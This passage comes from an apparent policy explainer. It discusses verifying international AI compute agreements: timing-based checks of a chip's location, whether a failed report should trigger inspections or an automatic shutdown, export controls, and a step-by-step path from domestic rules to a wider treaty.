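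States could start with a simpler claim, such as a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply within two milliseconds therefore shows that the signing key is within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari rates the software version of this check as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check locates the key, so it would mislead inspectors if someone had copied the key out of the chip, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

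A treaty also has to specify what happens after a failed or missing report. An automatic shutdown would give whoever controls it power over another country's computers, and Ansari expects many states to reject that. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies nuclear agreements, works with the consent of member states and can't switch off a reactor. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for challenge inspections, may be a better model. Under a similar rule, a failed report from a declared data centre would entitle the other side to send inspectors within a fixed time.

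Governments would probably keep their existing controls during this period. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could reduce the need for chip export restrictions, but that confidence might have to be "extremely high" before a government lifted existing ones. Monitoring could more easily persuade a government not to extend restrictions to more countries.

Ansari recommends starting with domestic rules, then moving to bilateral agreements and later a wider treaty, much as US-Soviet agreements preceded wider nuclear ones. That order did not always hold, since the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968, before the first US-Soviet limits on strategic arms. Two states could begin with a confidential test of one model, using the method from the Gemini evaluation on machines in a third country. Each would learn how the other handles approvals and failed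 checks before either relied on a report for its security.
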